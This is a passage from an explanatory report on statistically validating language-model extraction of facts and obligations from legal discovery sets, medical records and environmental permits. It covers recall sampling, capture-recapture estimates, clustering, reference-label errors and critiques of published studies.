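Later courts have used the same design. In 2024, the court in the *Uber* litigation over sexual assaults on passengers rejected a plan to rely on an elusion test alone and required samples of the same size from the same three piles. It ordered disclosure of recall but did not require a particular percentage. In *In re Insulin Pricing Litigation*, Express Scripts wanted its test to exclude documents that had gone through quality control. The judge ordered the *Broiler Chicken* method, including samples from the full collection, but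 declined to set a stopping point in advance, according to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute* (2025).

Parties also argue about sample size. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), the plaintiffs proposed 98% confidence with a margin of error of 2 percentage points, and OpenAI proposed 95% with a margin of 5, according to the law firm Sidley. Under the usual worst-case assumption, the plaintiffs' proposal requires a sample of about 3,380 documents and OpenAI's requires 385.

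Two July 2026 orders from the federal court for Northern California show how practice with language models now varies. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn used a generative AI tool, Relativity aiR, to make the final decisions on which documents were responsive, and people checked samples of the results. The plaintiffs asked for the tool's error rate and its elusion estimates, which measure the share of rejected documents that were in fact responsive. The judge treated the tool as an ordinary form of technology-assisted review (TAR) and refused the request because the plaintiffs had identified no specific gap in what LinkedIn produced, and the size of the collection, 204,444 documents, was not reason enough (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026, *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*).

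The parties in *James v. Cerebras* agreed to much more than those in *Schulte*, a contrast summed up by the title of Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026). Each side must disclose its model, its prompts and any later changes to them, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). They must also test the discarded documents with a sample large enough for 95% confidence and a margin of error of 2 percentage points, and they expect no more than 3% of those documents to be relevant (the elusion rate).

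A review can meet the 3% limit on elusion and still miss many relevant items. If only 2% of a collection is responsive, a review that found nothing would have an elusion of 2% and would pass. In the permit example, 3% elusion would mean 270 missed obligations and a recall of 77%.

These recall levels are a poor guide for a compliance calendar, though the sampling methods transfer much better. Discovery rules require a reasonable search in proportion to the case, and many of the missed documents repeat what the other side already has. In a permit with 200 conditions, extraction at 75% recall would miss 50, and each could be a separate duty.

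Lawyers also have good reason to measure recall instead of trusting their impression of it. Ahmadia and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron in which experienced legal staff believed their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, when the searches had found about 20%.

### Estimating misses from two independent reviews

With capture-recapture estimation, reviewers don't have to read a large discarded pile. Biologists use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch already have marks. For a permit, two people list the obligations separately and compare their lists.

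Suppose Ana finds 180 obligations, Ben finds 170, and 153 are on both lists. Ana found 153 of Ben's 170, so her recall is about 90%. If she found 90% of all the obligations, the permit has about 180 / 0.9 = 200. In general:

Estimated total = (Ana's items × Ben's items) / items on both lists

Together they found 197 different obligations (180 + 170 − 153), so about three are probably still missing.

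The formula assumes that Ana is equally likely to find an obligation whether or not Ben found it. But reviewers tend to find the same easy items and miss the same hard ones, which makes the lists overlap too much and the estimated total too low. For example, if neither opened an appendix with 20 more obligations, their lists and the estimate of 200 would stay the same. The true total would be 220, and Ana's recall would be 82% instead of 90%.

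Two models with the same prompt and passage filter are a particularly bad pair, because all four models in Gun's study of debt covenants missed the same clauses. A pipeline and a person who reads the original document separately make a better pair. The estimate is best treated as a minimum for the number of missed obligations. If even that minimum is too high, the pipeline fails, but a low estimate doesn't show that the pipeline is good enough.

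Estimating recall from the model's probabilities takes less manual review. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) describes a rule that adds up the probabilities for the documents already reviewed and for those still unread, then estimates recall from the two sums. If the 9,000 unflagged sentences had an average probability of 0.2%, the estimate would be 18 missed obligations, compared with the 45 estimated from the sample in the permit example. Like the threshold for flagging doubtful items, this rule works only if the model's probabilities are accurate.

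### Errors that come in clusters

The 66 obligations in *Who Gets Heeded?* all came from one rule, so the interval calculated from them can't be used to estimate precision on other rules. Errors often cluster within a document, so repeated checks on the same document are less informative.

Statisticians measure the effect of clustering with the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of sentences checked per document, and ρ measures how alike the results within a document are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different documents) to 1 (identical). Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independent checks that would give the same amount of information.

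Suppose the 600 sentences came from 20 permits, 30 from each, and ρ was 0.1. The design effect would be 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, so the sample would be equivalent to only about 154 independent checks. The lower limit on recall would fall from 87% to about 75%. Taking six sentences from each of 100 permits would reduce the design effect to 1.5, and the 600 sentences would then be equivalent to 400 independent checks.

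If the team draws its 600 sentences at random from all 9,000, clustering doesn't undermine the estimate for those 9,000. But clustering still matters if the team wants to predict how the pipeline will do on next year's permits, because the number of different permits in the test can then matter more than the number of sentences.

### Rare duties with serious consequences

A random sample may contain almost none of the duties that matter most. Suppose 300 of the 9,000 unflagged sentences are in sections about spills and emergencies. A random sample of 600 would include about 20 of them. If those 20 contained no missed duties, the team could rule out only a miss rate above about 14% in those sections.

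The solution is to divide the text into groups, or strata, and sample each one separately. There are only 300 emergency sentences, so the team can read them all. If it finds two missed duties there, and three more in a random sample of 600 from the other 8,700, the estimated total is 2 + 8,700 × 3 / 600, or about 46. The team has to scale each group's result separately because it read a much larger share of the emergency sentences than of the others.

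Ahmadia and colleagues consider a simple random sample sufficient for most discovery and would stratify only with a specific reason to expect groups to differ. Compliance work often has such a reason, since a missed spill notification can have far worse consequences than a missed administrative notice.

### Why a test set wears out

A team that adjusts its prompt after seeing the test results can no longer use that test to prove accuracy. Suppose it tries 20 prompts on the same 100 sentences, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 90%. If their errors were unrelated, the best prompt would score about 95% by luck alone. Different prompts usually make some of the same errors, so the gap would be smaller, but the best score would still tend to be too high.

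Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that teams reviewing documents with a language model develop the prompt on one small set of documents, then test it on a separate random sample of about 1,000 before using it on the whole collection. They usually recommend another test at the end. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells such a tool, but this advice makes the tool harder to approve.

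They also suggest that test readers first decide without seeing the model's answer, then review any disagreements and change their minds if they wish, with a log of every change. The review can correct mistakes, but it can also pull readers towards the model's answer. Reporting the scores from before and after the review would show how much it changed them.

Their advice on targets suits litigation better than compliance. They warn lawyers against committing to a specific target before a review, and suggest leaving room to renegotiate if meeting it proves too expensive. Opposing parties can agree to accept a weaker search, but a company can't negotiate away the duties in its permit, so lowering the target after a bad result would defeat the purpose of the test.

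### A test protocol to fix in advance

The team should write down each of these points before anyone sees a result. The numbers fit the example with 10,000 sentences.

1. **Claim.** The pipeline finds at least 90% of the reporting obligations in one regulator's permits. The plan defines a reporting obligation and how to count a sentence that contains two.
2. **Version.** The team freezes the model, prompt, parser and passage filter, and tests them on permits that no one used during development.
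3. **Acceptance criterion.** The lower 95% confidence limit on recall must be at least 90%. Only the lower limit matters here, so the team uses a one-sided limit, as *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) does for deciding when a document review can stop. With 900 confirmed obligations, the pipeline may have missed no more than 100.
4. **Sample.** The team draws 700 unflagged sentences at random from all the permits and mixes in 100 flagged ones, including some that the reviewer rejected. Two lawyers label them without seeing the pipeline's answers, and a third settles disagreements. They also read every sentence about spills and emergencies.
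5. **Failure rule.** The pipeline passes if the 700 unflagged sentences contain at most three obligations and the emergency sections contain no missed duty. Any obligation that the reviewer wrongly rejected counts as a miss, and the team then reads all the rejected sentences and adds their misses to the total. No one may extend the sample to rescue a failed result. A pipeline with 98% recall would pass the 700-sentence check about 95% of the time, but one with 95% recall would pass only about half the time.
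6. **After a failure.** The team finds the cause, fixes it and draws a new sample. It reports the failed test along with the later one.
7. **Expiry.** The result applies to the tested version and type of permit. A new model, a changed prompt or a different kind of document requires a new test.

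## Validating extraction from medical records

Even an expert can have trouble finding some facts in a patient's records, such as when a cancer spread or got worse. Aaron Cohen, an oncologist who leads oncology research at Flatiron Health, said that doctors document progression mainly for billing and to justify their decisions (Borfitz, 2025, *More Personalized Medicine Possible Using Large Language Models*). Documents in the same chart can contradict each other, or the fact may be missing from the chart.

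Researchers have traditionally relied on abstraction, in which trained people read each chart and fill in a form. Most tests of language models therefore compare them with abstractors, who also make mistakes. Flatiron, a US company that supplies drug makers with research data from cancer patients' records, has developed a validation method based on that comparison.

### The three parts of VALID

Flatiron calls its method VALID, for Validation of Accuracy for LLM/ML-Extracted Information and Data. Estevez, Singh and colleagues (2025) described it in a preprint, *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data*, and a journal version by Estevez, Singh, Dyson and colleagues followed in March 2026. It has three parts:

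| Part | What the team does | Invented example of an error it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for each variable | Compares the model's answers with those of expert abstractors, using precision, recall and F1 | The model often misses that a cancer has spread |
| Automated checks | Searches the records for impossible or conflicting values | A patient starts treatment after dying |
| Replication | Repeats an analysis whose result is known from human-abstracted data or an outside source | Patients on one drug seem to live far too long |

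A date can be close enough to the reference to count as correct and still conflict with other dates in the record. Suppose a scan on 12 March shows that a patient's cancer has spread, and the patient starts treatment for the spread on 15 March. The model gets the treatment date right but dates the spread to 20 March. If the test accepts any date within 30 days of the reference, as in one Flatiron study, the eight-day error counts as correct. But the record now shows treatment for metastatic cancer starting five days before the cancer spread, and an automated check can flag that.

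The error could also affect research results. Software that sorts treatments by date would assign this one to the earlier stage of the disease, so a study of first treatments for metastatic cancer could miss the patient. Cohen (2025), in *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?*, warns that dates wrong by only days can put events out of order.

Automated checks catch only errors that create a conflict. If the model had dated the spread to 4 March, the error would be just as large, but the events would be in the right order and the record would pass.

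Replication tests the data on the kind of question a researcher will ask. Cohen gives the example of a dataset that records cancer pills accurately overall but could still be inaccurate for the one pill a study is about. Small errors in several variables could also add up to a biased result.

Replicating a known result can fail to reveal errors that cancel out. If a model dated half of all metastatic diagnoses two months early and the other half two months late, median survival might barely change, even though every date would be wrong. Those errors could be acceptable in a survival study, but not for a doctor using one patient's record. Matching a known result is also weaker evidence when the next study involves a different drug or group of patients.

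### Scoring the model and a person against a second person

For the first part of VALID, Flatiron has two abstractors read the same chart separately. The team uses the second abstractor's answers as the reference labels and scores both the model and the first abstractor against them.

The first abstractor's score is needed to interpret the model's. Suppose the task is a yes-or-no question that each abstractor gets wrong 8% of the time and the model gets wrong 5% of the time, with independent errors. Two answers match when both are right or both are wrong:

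- Model's score = 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.08 = 87.8%
- First abstractor's score = 0.92 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.08 = 85.3%

The second abstractor's mistakes lowered the model's score to 87.8%, about seven points below its true accuracy. Comparing that score with the first abstractor's 85.3% still correctly shows that the model is slightly better than a person.

In practice the errors won't be independent. Flatiron trains its abstractors on the same rules and instructs the model to approach the task as they do. Cohen told Borfitz that cases that are hard for people tend to be hard for the model too. If the model and both abstractors misread a vague note in the same way, the shared mistake counts as a success. Gun's four models similarly agreed with one another while missing the same debt covenants. The design is a good test of whether a model could replace an abstractor, but it can't establish that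 either is right.

Cohen argues that people find "within 5 percentage points of an expert" easier to understand than "80% recall", but the gap is hard to interpret without both scores. A model with an F1 of 0.93 against a person's 0.95 is two points behind, and so is a model with 0.63 against a person's 0.65, but in the second case neither the model nor the person extracts the variable reliably.

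### What Flatiron found

*Using large language models for scalable extraction of real-world progression events* (Cohen, Krismer, Magee and colleagues, 2025) describes Flatiron's largest test by number of diseases, in which a version of Anthropic's Claude extracted progression events in 14 types of cancer. Flatiron Health (2025) announced that the model's F1 scores were similar to those of expert abstractors, and that estimates of how long patients lived without progression were nearly identical. The announcement gives no figures for either result, so readers can't tell how close they were.

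The model performed worse than Flatiron wanted on endometrial cancer, melanoma and liver cancer. It had trouble distinguishing the tests that first diagnose advanced disease from early signs of progression. These cancers typically spread locally, and the charts were often unclear about which of the two a doctor was describing. The model also lacked the answer when it was given too few documents, and started to invent one when it was given too many.

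Two later studies applied all three parts of VALID to prostate cancer. Ward, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested a US dataset and presented the results at a conference in May. Lhoste, Sujenthiran and colleagues (2026) tested a UK dataset and presented theirs in November. Neither abstract names the language model.

| | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the dataset | 373,524 | 13,901 |
| Patients abstracted twice | 349 to 500 per test set | 587 |
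| F1 gap between model and abstractors, first diagnosis date | 2.10 points | Within 2.6 points |
| F1 gap, metastatic diagnosis date | 2.11 points | Within 2.3 points |
| F1 gap, whether the cancer still responds to hormone treatment | 0.52 points | Not reported |
| Median survival on hormone-pathway drugs, model data and human data | 25.3 and 24.4 months | 44.8 and 42.3 months |
| Median survival on a second type of drug, model data and human data | 15.8 and 15.9 months (PARP inhibitors) | 37.1 and 37.0 months (taxane chemotherapy) |

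The two countries' survival figures cover different groups of patients, so only the comparison within each country is meaningful. The UK study accepted dates within 30 days.

For the automated checks, the UK team looked at surgery to remove the prostate, which should be rare once a cancer has spread. Only 0.3% of patients whose cancer had spread by diagnosis had a record of the operation, compared with 15.2% of those whose cancer spread later. The team also compared its data with the national cancer registry. One-year survival for stage IV patients was 85.4% in the model's data and 84.3% in the registry. The share of patients with metastatic cancer at diagnosis differed slightly more, at 18.6% in the model's data and 16.4% in the registry.

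Flatiron is evaluating its own product here. Every author of both prostate abstracts works for the company. In *High-quality, validated AI-enabled research*, Hankinson (2026) tells drug makers that VALID lets Flatiron say with confidence whether its data are suitable for a regulatory submission. Neither abstract reports the F1 scores themselves or a confidence interval for the gaps.

Hankinson also calls the US survival results "clinically interchangeable", a stronger claim than the evidence supports for the hormone-pathway drugs. The 95% intervals are 24.9 to 25.8 months for the model's data and 23.7 to 25.1 for the human data. If the two datasets were independent samples, a gap of 0.9 months would be about twice its standard error, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it. The gap may arise because the datasets include different patients, and it may be too small to matter to a doctor.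 But a drug maker comparing a new treatment with this dataset should allow for it.

Accuracy can also vary between groups of patients. In a Flatiron study of breast cancer diagnoses, recall was higher for Black patients than for White patients, and lower for people aged 75 and over than for younger people. Cohen suggested to Borfitz that some older patients spend the winter in another state and see a different doctor there, so their local charts are incomplete. If so, a better prompt can't recover the missing facts.

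The definition of progression also matters, because two accurate pipelines that define it differently could report very different rates for the same patients. Flatiron's usual rule requires a treating clinician to confirm progression, so a radiologist's report alone is not enough. For prostate cancer, the company also tried counting rises in PSA, a blood protein used to track the disease. Depending on the stage of treatment, 20% to 36% of patients had progression that showed only in their PSA results. A change of treatment or death followed 23% to 33% of these events, compared with 41% to 57% of the events that clinicians documented.

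### Tests by hospital researchers

Several groups outside Flatiron have tested models on their own hospitals' records. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Chen, Maddali and colleagues, 2026) asked ten yes-or-no questions about notes from a Stanford clinic for interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that scar or inflame the lungs. *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used breast cancer records from five Korean hospitals.

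In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026) filled in research forms from the notes of prostate cancer patients in Germany who had radiotherapy. In *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records*, Schwartz, Anderson and colleagues (2026) extracted pain and improvement scores for US patients who had low-dose radiation for arthritis.

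| Study | Test sample | Model | Model's result | People's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 100 notes, 10 questions each | 12 models; gpt-oss-120b did best | 97.5% correct | 96.2% on average for three physicians |
| Kang and colleagues | 50 patients, 18 facts each | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.8% correct | 100%, on 50 different patients |
| Nachbar and colleagues | 10 patients, 36 notes | Llama 3.1 8B | 83.8% matched | About 92.5% of routine entries correct |
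| Schwartz and colleagues | 26 patients, 130 scores | Microsoft Copilot, August 2025 | 92.3% of pain scores and 94.2% of improvement scores matched | Not scored separately |

The lung disease study has the strongest result for the models. Seven of the twelve were not significantly less accurate than the physicians, even though the test favoured the physicians because they had agreed on the reference answers themselves. The published interval for gpt-oss-120b, 97.3% to 97.7%, is too narrow to include the uncertainty from the choice of patients. Treating the model's 1,000 answers as independent would give an interval of about 96.3% to 98.3%.

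Accuracy depended heavily on the type of question. Nearly every model was almost perfect at determining whether a patient had sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that doctors usually confirm with a biopsy. Accuracy was generally only 80% to 90% when models had to determine whether breathing symptoms had got worse. Some notes recorded an increased cough in one section and "clinically stable" in another, often because a doctor had copied old text forward. When gpt-oss-120b had to name the type of lung disease instead of answering yes or no, its accuracy fell to 91.1%.

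The Korean study set an accuracy threshold of 90%, and its model got 817 of 900 facts correct (90.8%). The 95% Wilson interval is 88.7% to 92.5%, so the true accuracy could be below the threshold. Allowing for errors that cluster within patients would widen the interval.

The model's main weakness in that study was combining events. Of the 260 patients who had several operations, it put the sequence together correctly for only 53%. It also left the cancer stage blank more often than the physicians did (12.2% of patients vs. 3.1%), but left lymph node results blank less often (8.8% vs. 21.5%).

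In Kang and colleagues' study, the model and the physicians reviewed different patients, and the model worked from extracted data while the physicians used the full hospital records, so the results are hard to interpret. For example, the model's group had 41 recorded deaths and the physicians' group had 11. Kang and colleagues suggest that tired reviewers overlooked deaths, which is plausible, but nobody checked whether the extra deaths were real. The reported 91% saving in physician time is also overstated, because the physicians' form had 89 variables and the model's had 31.

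In the arthritis study, all six wrong pain scores were within two points of the correct score on a ten-point scale, and Schwartz and colleagues call these errors minor. They might matter in a trial that counted a two-point drop as success. The model also found one score that the human reviewers had missed, and abstraction time fell from about 30 minutes per patient to two or three.

### How often people get it wrong

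The German study measured errors in patient data that nurses and physicians had already entered in an international research database. A medical physicist checked the entries for the ten test patients and found that about 7.5% needed correcting. Most corrections were to dates, such as the date of diagnosis. Notes often repeated these dates or gave only a month, and staff were working under time pressure.

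On those ten patients, the staff were still more accurate than the model: about 92.5% of their entries were correct, against 83.8% of the model's. The comparison may slightly overstate the staff's accuracy, because the physicist was checking their existing answers instead of starting from a blank form. The model was also a small one from 2024, though a larger model from the same family, Llama 3.1 70B, did no better, at 80%.

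People and models tend to make some of the same mistakes, but people also make others. At Stanford, the physicians made errors because they didn't follow the question's instructions or overlooked details in long notes. Accuracy also varied more among the physicians than among most of the models. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* found that people checking a model's answers were more accurate than people working alone.

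### When the reference is wrong

A model's measured error rate can be well above or below its true one if the reference contains mistakes. Let d be the share of values on which the model and the reference differ, and r the share of reference values that are wrong. The model's true error rate, m, must satisfy:

d − r ≤ m ≤ d + r

The lower limit applies if the model was right every time the reference was wrong, and the upper limit if the model repeated every mistake in the reference.

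Nachbar and colleagues developed their prompts on 90 patients whose database entries they had only spot-checked. The model's output differed from 16.4% of those entries. If 7.5% of the entries were wrong, as in the test set, the model's true error rate was between 8.9% and 23.9%.

After the physicist corrected the reference labels in the test set, the model still matched only 83.8% of them, almost the same as the 83.6% it matched in the development set. This suggests that bad labels explain little of the overall disagreement and that most mismatches were probably the model's errors, although ten patients are too few to be sure.

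The results were different for the date of each patient's first ECOG score, which rates how well someone can manage daily activities. The database had no date for 24 patients, and the model supplied one for each. The original scoring counted all 24 as mismatches. When the team reread the notes, they found dates for 23 of these patients, so the reference was wrong in those cases. But the model had got 14 of the dates right, so accepting all its answers would have put ten wrong dates in the database.

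Teams often handle mistakes in the human reference labels by rechecking only the cases where the model and the labels disagree. The health data company Tempus did this for its own product in *An agentic AI workflow for automated high fidelity curation of cancer diagnosis*. The product's F1 score for cancer stage rose from 0.83 to more than 0.91 after reviewers corrected the labels.

Having a reviewer settle disagreements between the model and the abstractor is legitimate, but it misses the errors they share. Suppose they agree on 900 of 1,000 values, and the reviewer decides that the model was right on 50 of the other 100. The model's accuracy appears to rise from 90% to 95%. If both were wrong on 27 of the 900 values they agreed on, its true accuracy would be 92.3%. A fair review also needs to include a random sample of the values on which they agree.

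Thorough review takes a lot of time, so studies often do little of it. For *Deriving Real-World Evidence from Non-English Electronic Medical Records*, five oncologists labelled the breast cancer records of 366 patients, and a senior oncologist rechecked the records of only 37. The study also counts a value as a match when both the model and the oncologist left it blank. That is reasonable if the value isn't in the record, but if both overlooked it, the model's omission is counted as correct.

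Averages across fields can mislead too. In the German study, the hospital's name matched every time, but all the patients came from one hospital, so a program that always printed that name would have done as well. By contrast, only 17% of some ECOG dates matched.

*VISTA Architect* (2026) extracted 15 facts for each of 1,180 cancer patients using GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and got every date of birth and sex right. These two facts are among the easiest to find, so this result is little evidence of accuracy on dates of progression. GPT-5 also judged the results, and clinicians checked its judgments for only 30 patients.

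### Why 99% on synthetic letters is an upper bound

The highest scores come from synthetic records. In *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models*, May, Greß and colleagues (2025) wrote a table of 14 facts for each of 240 imaginary lung cancer patients. Two language models turned the tables into doctors' letters, and a third, Gemini 2.5 Pro, extracted the facts from the letters. It averaged 99.5% on batches of 40 letters, while a person who did one batch scored 98.0%.

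This design avoids bad reference labels, since the table is right by definition. But it makes the task easier, because the letter's writer had the answers and was trying to include them. A doctor writing a real note may not yet know whether the cancer has progressed. May and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound.

Real charts are also much longer. Each imaginary patient had one letter of 109 to 3,147 words. Tempus's patients had an average of 266 documents each, and the median patient in *VISTA Architect* had 3,255 recorded events over eight and a half years. A model has to pick the right date from many, and earlier doctors may have disagreed about which one is right.

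May and colleagues tested part of this difference by introducing a typing error, a contradiction or ambiguity, and a missing fact into each of 40 letters. The typing errors did not affect accuracy, but the contradictions and especially the missing facts reduced it substantially. Having the model flag problems first and a person resolve them restored almost all of the lost accuracy. The person in that test could supply the missing information, but in a hospital someone might have to phone another clinic for it, or it might not exist.

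### What drug-safety reporting would need

None of these studies reports how often a model misses a side effect that a company must report to FDA. Their scores can't simply be applied to drug-safety work, because each case there has a legal deadline. A research dataset can still be useful with a few events missing if the survival curve stays the same, but a drug company that misses one serious, unexpected reaction has breached its reporting duty even if its yearly totals look normal.

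Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this risk. The lung disease study published both accuracy and recall, and the models rank differently on the two:

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | "Yes" answers missed per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 97.0% | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.5% | 91.3% | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 94.4% | 94.8% | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.0% | 79.6% | 20 |

GPT-4 was less accurate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but missed fewer facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 92% accurate but missed one in five "yes" answers. About two-thirds of the correct answers were "no", and a model can score well on those by answering "no" when unsure. Reportable side effects could be much rarer in a company's incoming messages than "yes" answers were here, which would make accuracy even less informative. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may miss fewer facts.

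One of the Stanford questions, whether the patient had been hospitalized for a breathing problem, resembles a drug-safety decision. The prompt excluded emergency room visits, which makes sense for a lung disease database. In drug safety, that exclusion could be dangerous because FDA's definition of a serious event can include one that needed intensive treatment in an emergency room. A team that reused the prompt would miss such events even if the model followed it perfectly.

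The scoring of dates would also have to change. Accepting any date within 30 days of the correct one is reasonable when survival runs to years, but a company has only 15 days to report a serious, unexpected reaction. A receipt date recorded 20 days late would pass the test, even though the real deadline would have passed five days before the recorded date. The date of receipt should match exactly.

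VALID's comparison with human readers and its automated checks would still be useful. A safety team could have two people read the same messages separately, then report recall for the model and for each person only on serious, unexpected events. Automated checks could flag a record marked "not serious" whose source text mentions a hospital stay or a death. Replication would help less, because a company could match the expected number of side effects without reporting the right ones. Under FDA's draft guidance on AI, the company would still set its own acceptance criterion for recall.

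## Tests on environmental rules and permits

An environmental permit often expresses a duty as a single number, which is hard to interpret without its unit, averaging period and the place where it applies. Researchers have tested language models on US hydropower licences, US environmental rules, the permit conditions of two Dutch coke plants and Chinese enforcement cases. None of these tests compared a model's output with a full list of duties compiled independently by experts.

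### What makes permits difficult

*WuYu-EnvLE-Bench*, which draws on real Chinese enforcement cases, includes one about a water plant that discharges about 120,000 tonnes of wastewater a day. The plant's permit limits chemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution, to 30 mg/L, and officials measured 31 mg/L. The published case gives no averaging period, and the table shows how much the result depends on that period and on the unit.

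| How a pipeline records the limit | What a result of 31 mg/L would mean |
|---|---|
| 30 mg/L in every sample | A breach, by about 3% |
| 30 mg/L as a monthly average | No breach, if the other 29 days averaged 29 mg/L |
| 30 µg/L in every sample | A breach, at more than 1,000 times the limit |
| 30 g/L in every sample | No breach, at about 0.1% of the limit |

The averaging period also changes what the operator has to do. If the limit applies to every sample, the plant must keep each result at or below 30 mg/L, whereas a monthly average lets it offset a high result with lower ones but requires enough samples to calculate the average.

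Limits on chimney gases often use mg/Nm³, where N means the gas volume is corrected to a standard temperature and pressure. Suppose the limit is 100 mg/Nm³ and an instrument measures 70 mg in each cubic metre of gas at 200 °C. At 0 °C the gas would take up much less space, so the concentration would be about 121 mg/Nm³, which is over the limit. A pipeline that dropped the N would compare 70 with 100 and wrongly report compliance.

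Other difficulties come from how regulators write and maintain permits:

- **Site-specific conditions.** One file can cover several plants, so a pipeline can quote a condition perfectly and apply it to the wrong chimney.
- **Rules incorporated by reference.** The limit may be in another document. In one of the Chinese cases, a livestock farm's phosphate limit comes from a general wastewater standard, while another livestock case uses a standard written for livestock farms. The pipeline has to find the right one.
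- **Amendments.** The regulator's file for the Dutch plants still listed revoked conditions. US hydropower licences typically last 30 to 50 years, which leaves a lot of time for changes.
- **Scanned tables.** A lost decimal point can turn a limit of 0.5 into 5. When the researchers behind *Who Gets Heeded?* checked the text that software had recovered from 141 scanned comments, the median F1 for words was 0.99 but the mean was 0.95, so some documents came out much worse than most.

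### Hydropower licences

In November 2025, a team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory published *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction*. The team tested seven open-weight models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on eight licences that the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission issued between 2014 and 2017. They split the licences into 209 overlapping chunks and asked the models to extract 17 fields from each. Most fields were facts about the dam, such as its name and generating capacity. A few, such as the minimum water flow, were requirements the operator must meet.

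GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, supplied the reference answers, which the team calls a "bronze standard". No expert labelled the licences, so the scores measure agreement with GPT-4o mini. They also cover only the extracted values, whereas Circi and colleagues scored values and source passages separately.

The team tried four prompts and three checks (lenient, moderate and strict). In each check, the model reread the text and accepted or rejected each value it had extracted. Precision ranged from 3.4% to 85.3% with the checks, and fell as low as zero for one model without them.

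| Model and method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.6B, lenient check | 3.4% | 100% | 0.066 |
| Llama 3B, strict check | 5.4% | 100% | 0.102 |
| Qwen 32B, asked first whether each field was present | 2.5% | 99.4% | 0.048 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, moderate check | 85.3% | 36.8% | 0.515 |
| Qwen 32B, single prompt | 69.1% | 86.2% | 0.767 |
| Older software with fixed patterns | 41.9% | 79.5% | 0.549 |

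A small model could get perfect recall by accepting nearly everything, like the pipeline that returned 200 items for a permit with 50 obligations. There were 17 fields for each of 209 chunks, or 3,553 blanks to fill. If the licences gave a value for only 120 of them, a system that filled every blank and got those 120 right would have 100% recall but 3.4% precision. A reviewer would have to reject 3,433 false entries to find the 120 correct ones.

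The Oak Ridge team's explanation for the small models doesn't fit all the results. Under the strict check, 89% of Llama 3B's values were rejected, yet its recall was still 100%. Qwen 14B's recall was 49% before the checks and 100% after each of them, although a check that only removes values can't find missing ones. The recall figures before and after checking must therefore have been calculated on different bases, and the perfect scores are weak evidence about what the models found.

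The team also concludes that checking starts to work at a model size of about 14 billion parameters. It tested only one model of that size and none between 3 and 14 billion, so the threshold could be lower or specific to that model. Checking raised F1 from 0.551 to 0.640 for Qwen 14B and from 0.702 to 0.767 for Llama 70B, but it didn't improve Qwen 32B and at best made almost no difference to GPT-OSS 20B. All the models with 3 billion parameters or fewer did worse than the older pattern-matching software.

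The overall scores also don't show how poorly the models extracted stream temperature. With a single prompt, the best F1 for that field was 0.308, compared with 0.812 for generating capacity. The team suggests this is because the temperature rules are specialised and many licences don't contain them. A company whose main duty is to keep a river cool would learn little from the overall score.

### Duties in US environmental rules

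*Who Gets Heeded?* asks whether public comments lead the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to change particular duties in its rules. To answer that, two researchers at Columbia University had to list the duties in the proposed and final versions of each rule, as published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Their pipeline has three steps:

1. Grammar software searches the amended text for phrases such as "must", "shall" and "may not", and identifies who has to do what.
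2. GPT-5, a 2025 model, checks each candidate and splits sentences that contain several duties.
3. Another pass goes through each section for duties that the first search missed, such as those inside definitions, and sends them to GPT-5.

On one proposed rule, the third step added 278 verified obligations to the 569 from the grammar search. The grammar search alone therefore had a recall of at most 67%.

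The researchers ran the pipeline on 36 rulemakings from 2010 to 2022 and extracted 12,730 obligations from 29 of them. They say six of the other seven contained no new duties the pipeline could be expected to extract. In the seventh, the search missed the duties. A pipeline should flag empty results for a person to check.

The 95.5% precision reported for this pipeline counts borderline obligations as correct. The two researchers separately graded 66 obligations from the rule they had used for development, and agreed on every one. They rated 53 good, 10 borderline and 3 bad. Counting only the good ones as correct lowers precision to 80.3%, with a 95% interval of about 69% to 88%.

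All three bad records came from sentences such as "EPA may publish...", which give the agency a choice. The pipeline had treated them as duties on regulated companies. Simple code could flag most errors of this kind by looking for sentences where the agency is the subject and the verb is "may".

The next stage matched comments to obligations. Software first discarded pairs whose texts were too dissimilar, which left 398,509. A language model then classified 20,126 of these as pairs in which the comment addressed the obligation. The researchers checked 100 pairs without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with each other on all 100 about whether the comment addressed the obligation, and the model's kappa with each of them was 0.82. The model's kappa was about 0.70 on whether the comment supported or opposed the obligation.

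This audit can't detect relevant pairs that the first filter discarded. The researchers also didn't measure the extraction's recall, tested its precision on only one rule, and didn't try to extract duties incorporated by reference. The last omission is a serious gap for companies, since a rule can require a test method or limit that appears only in another document.

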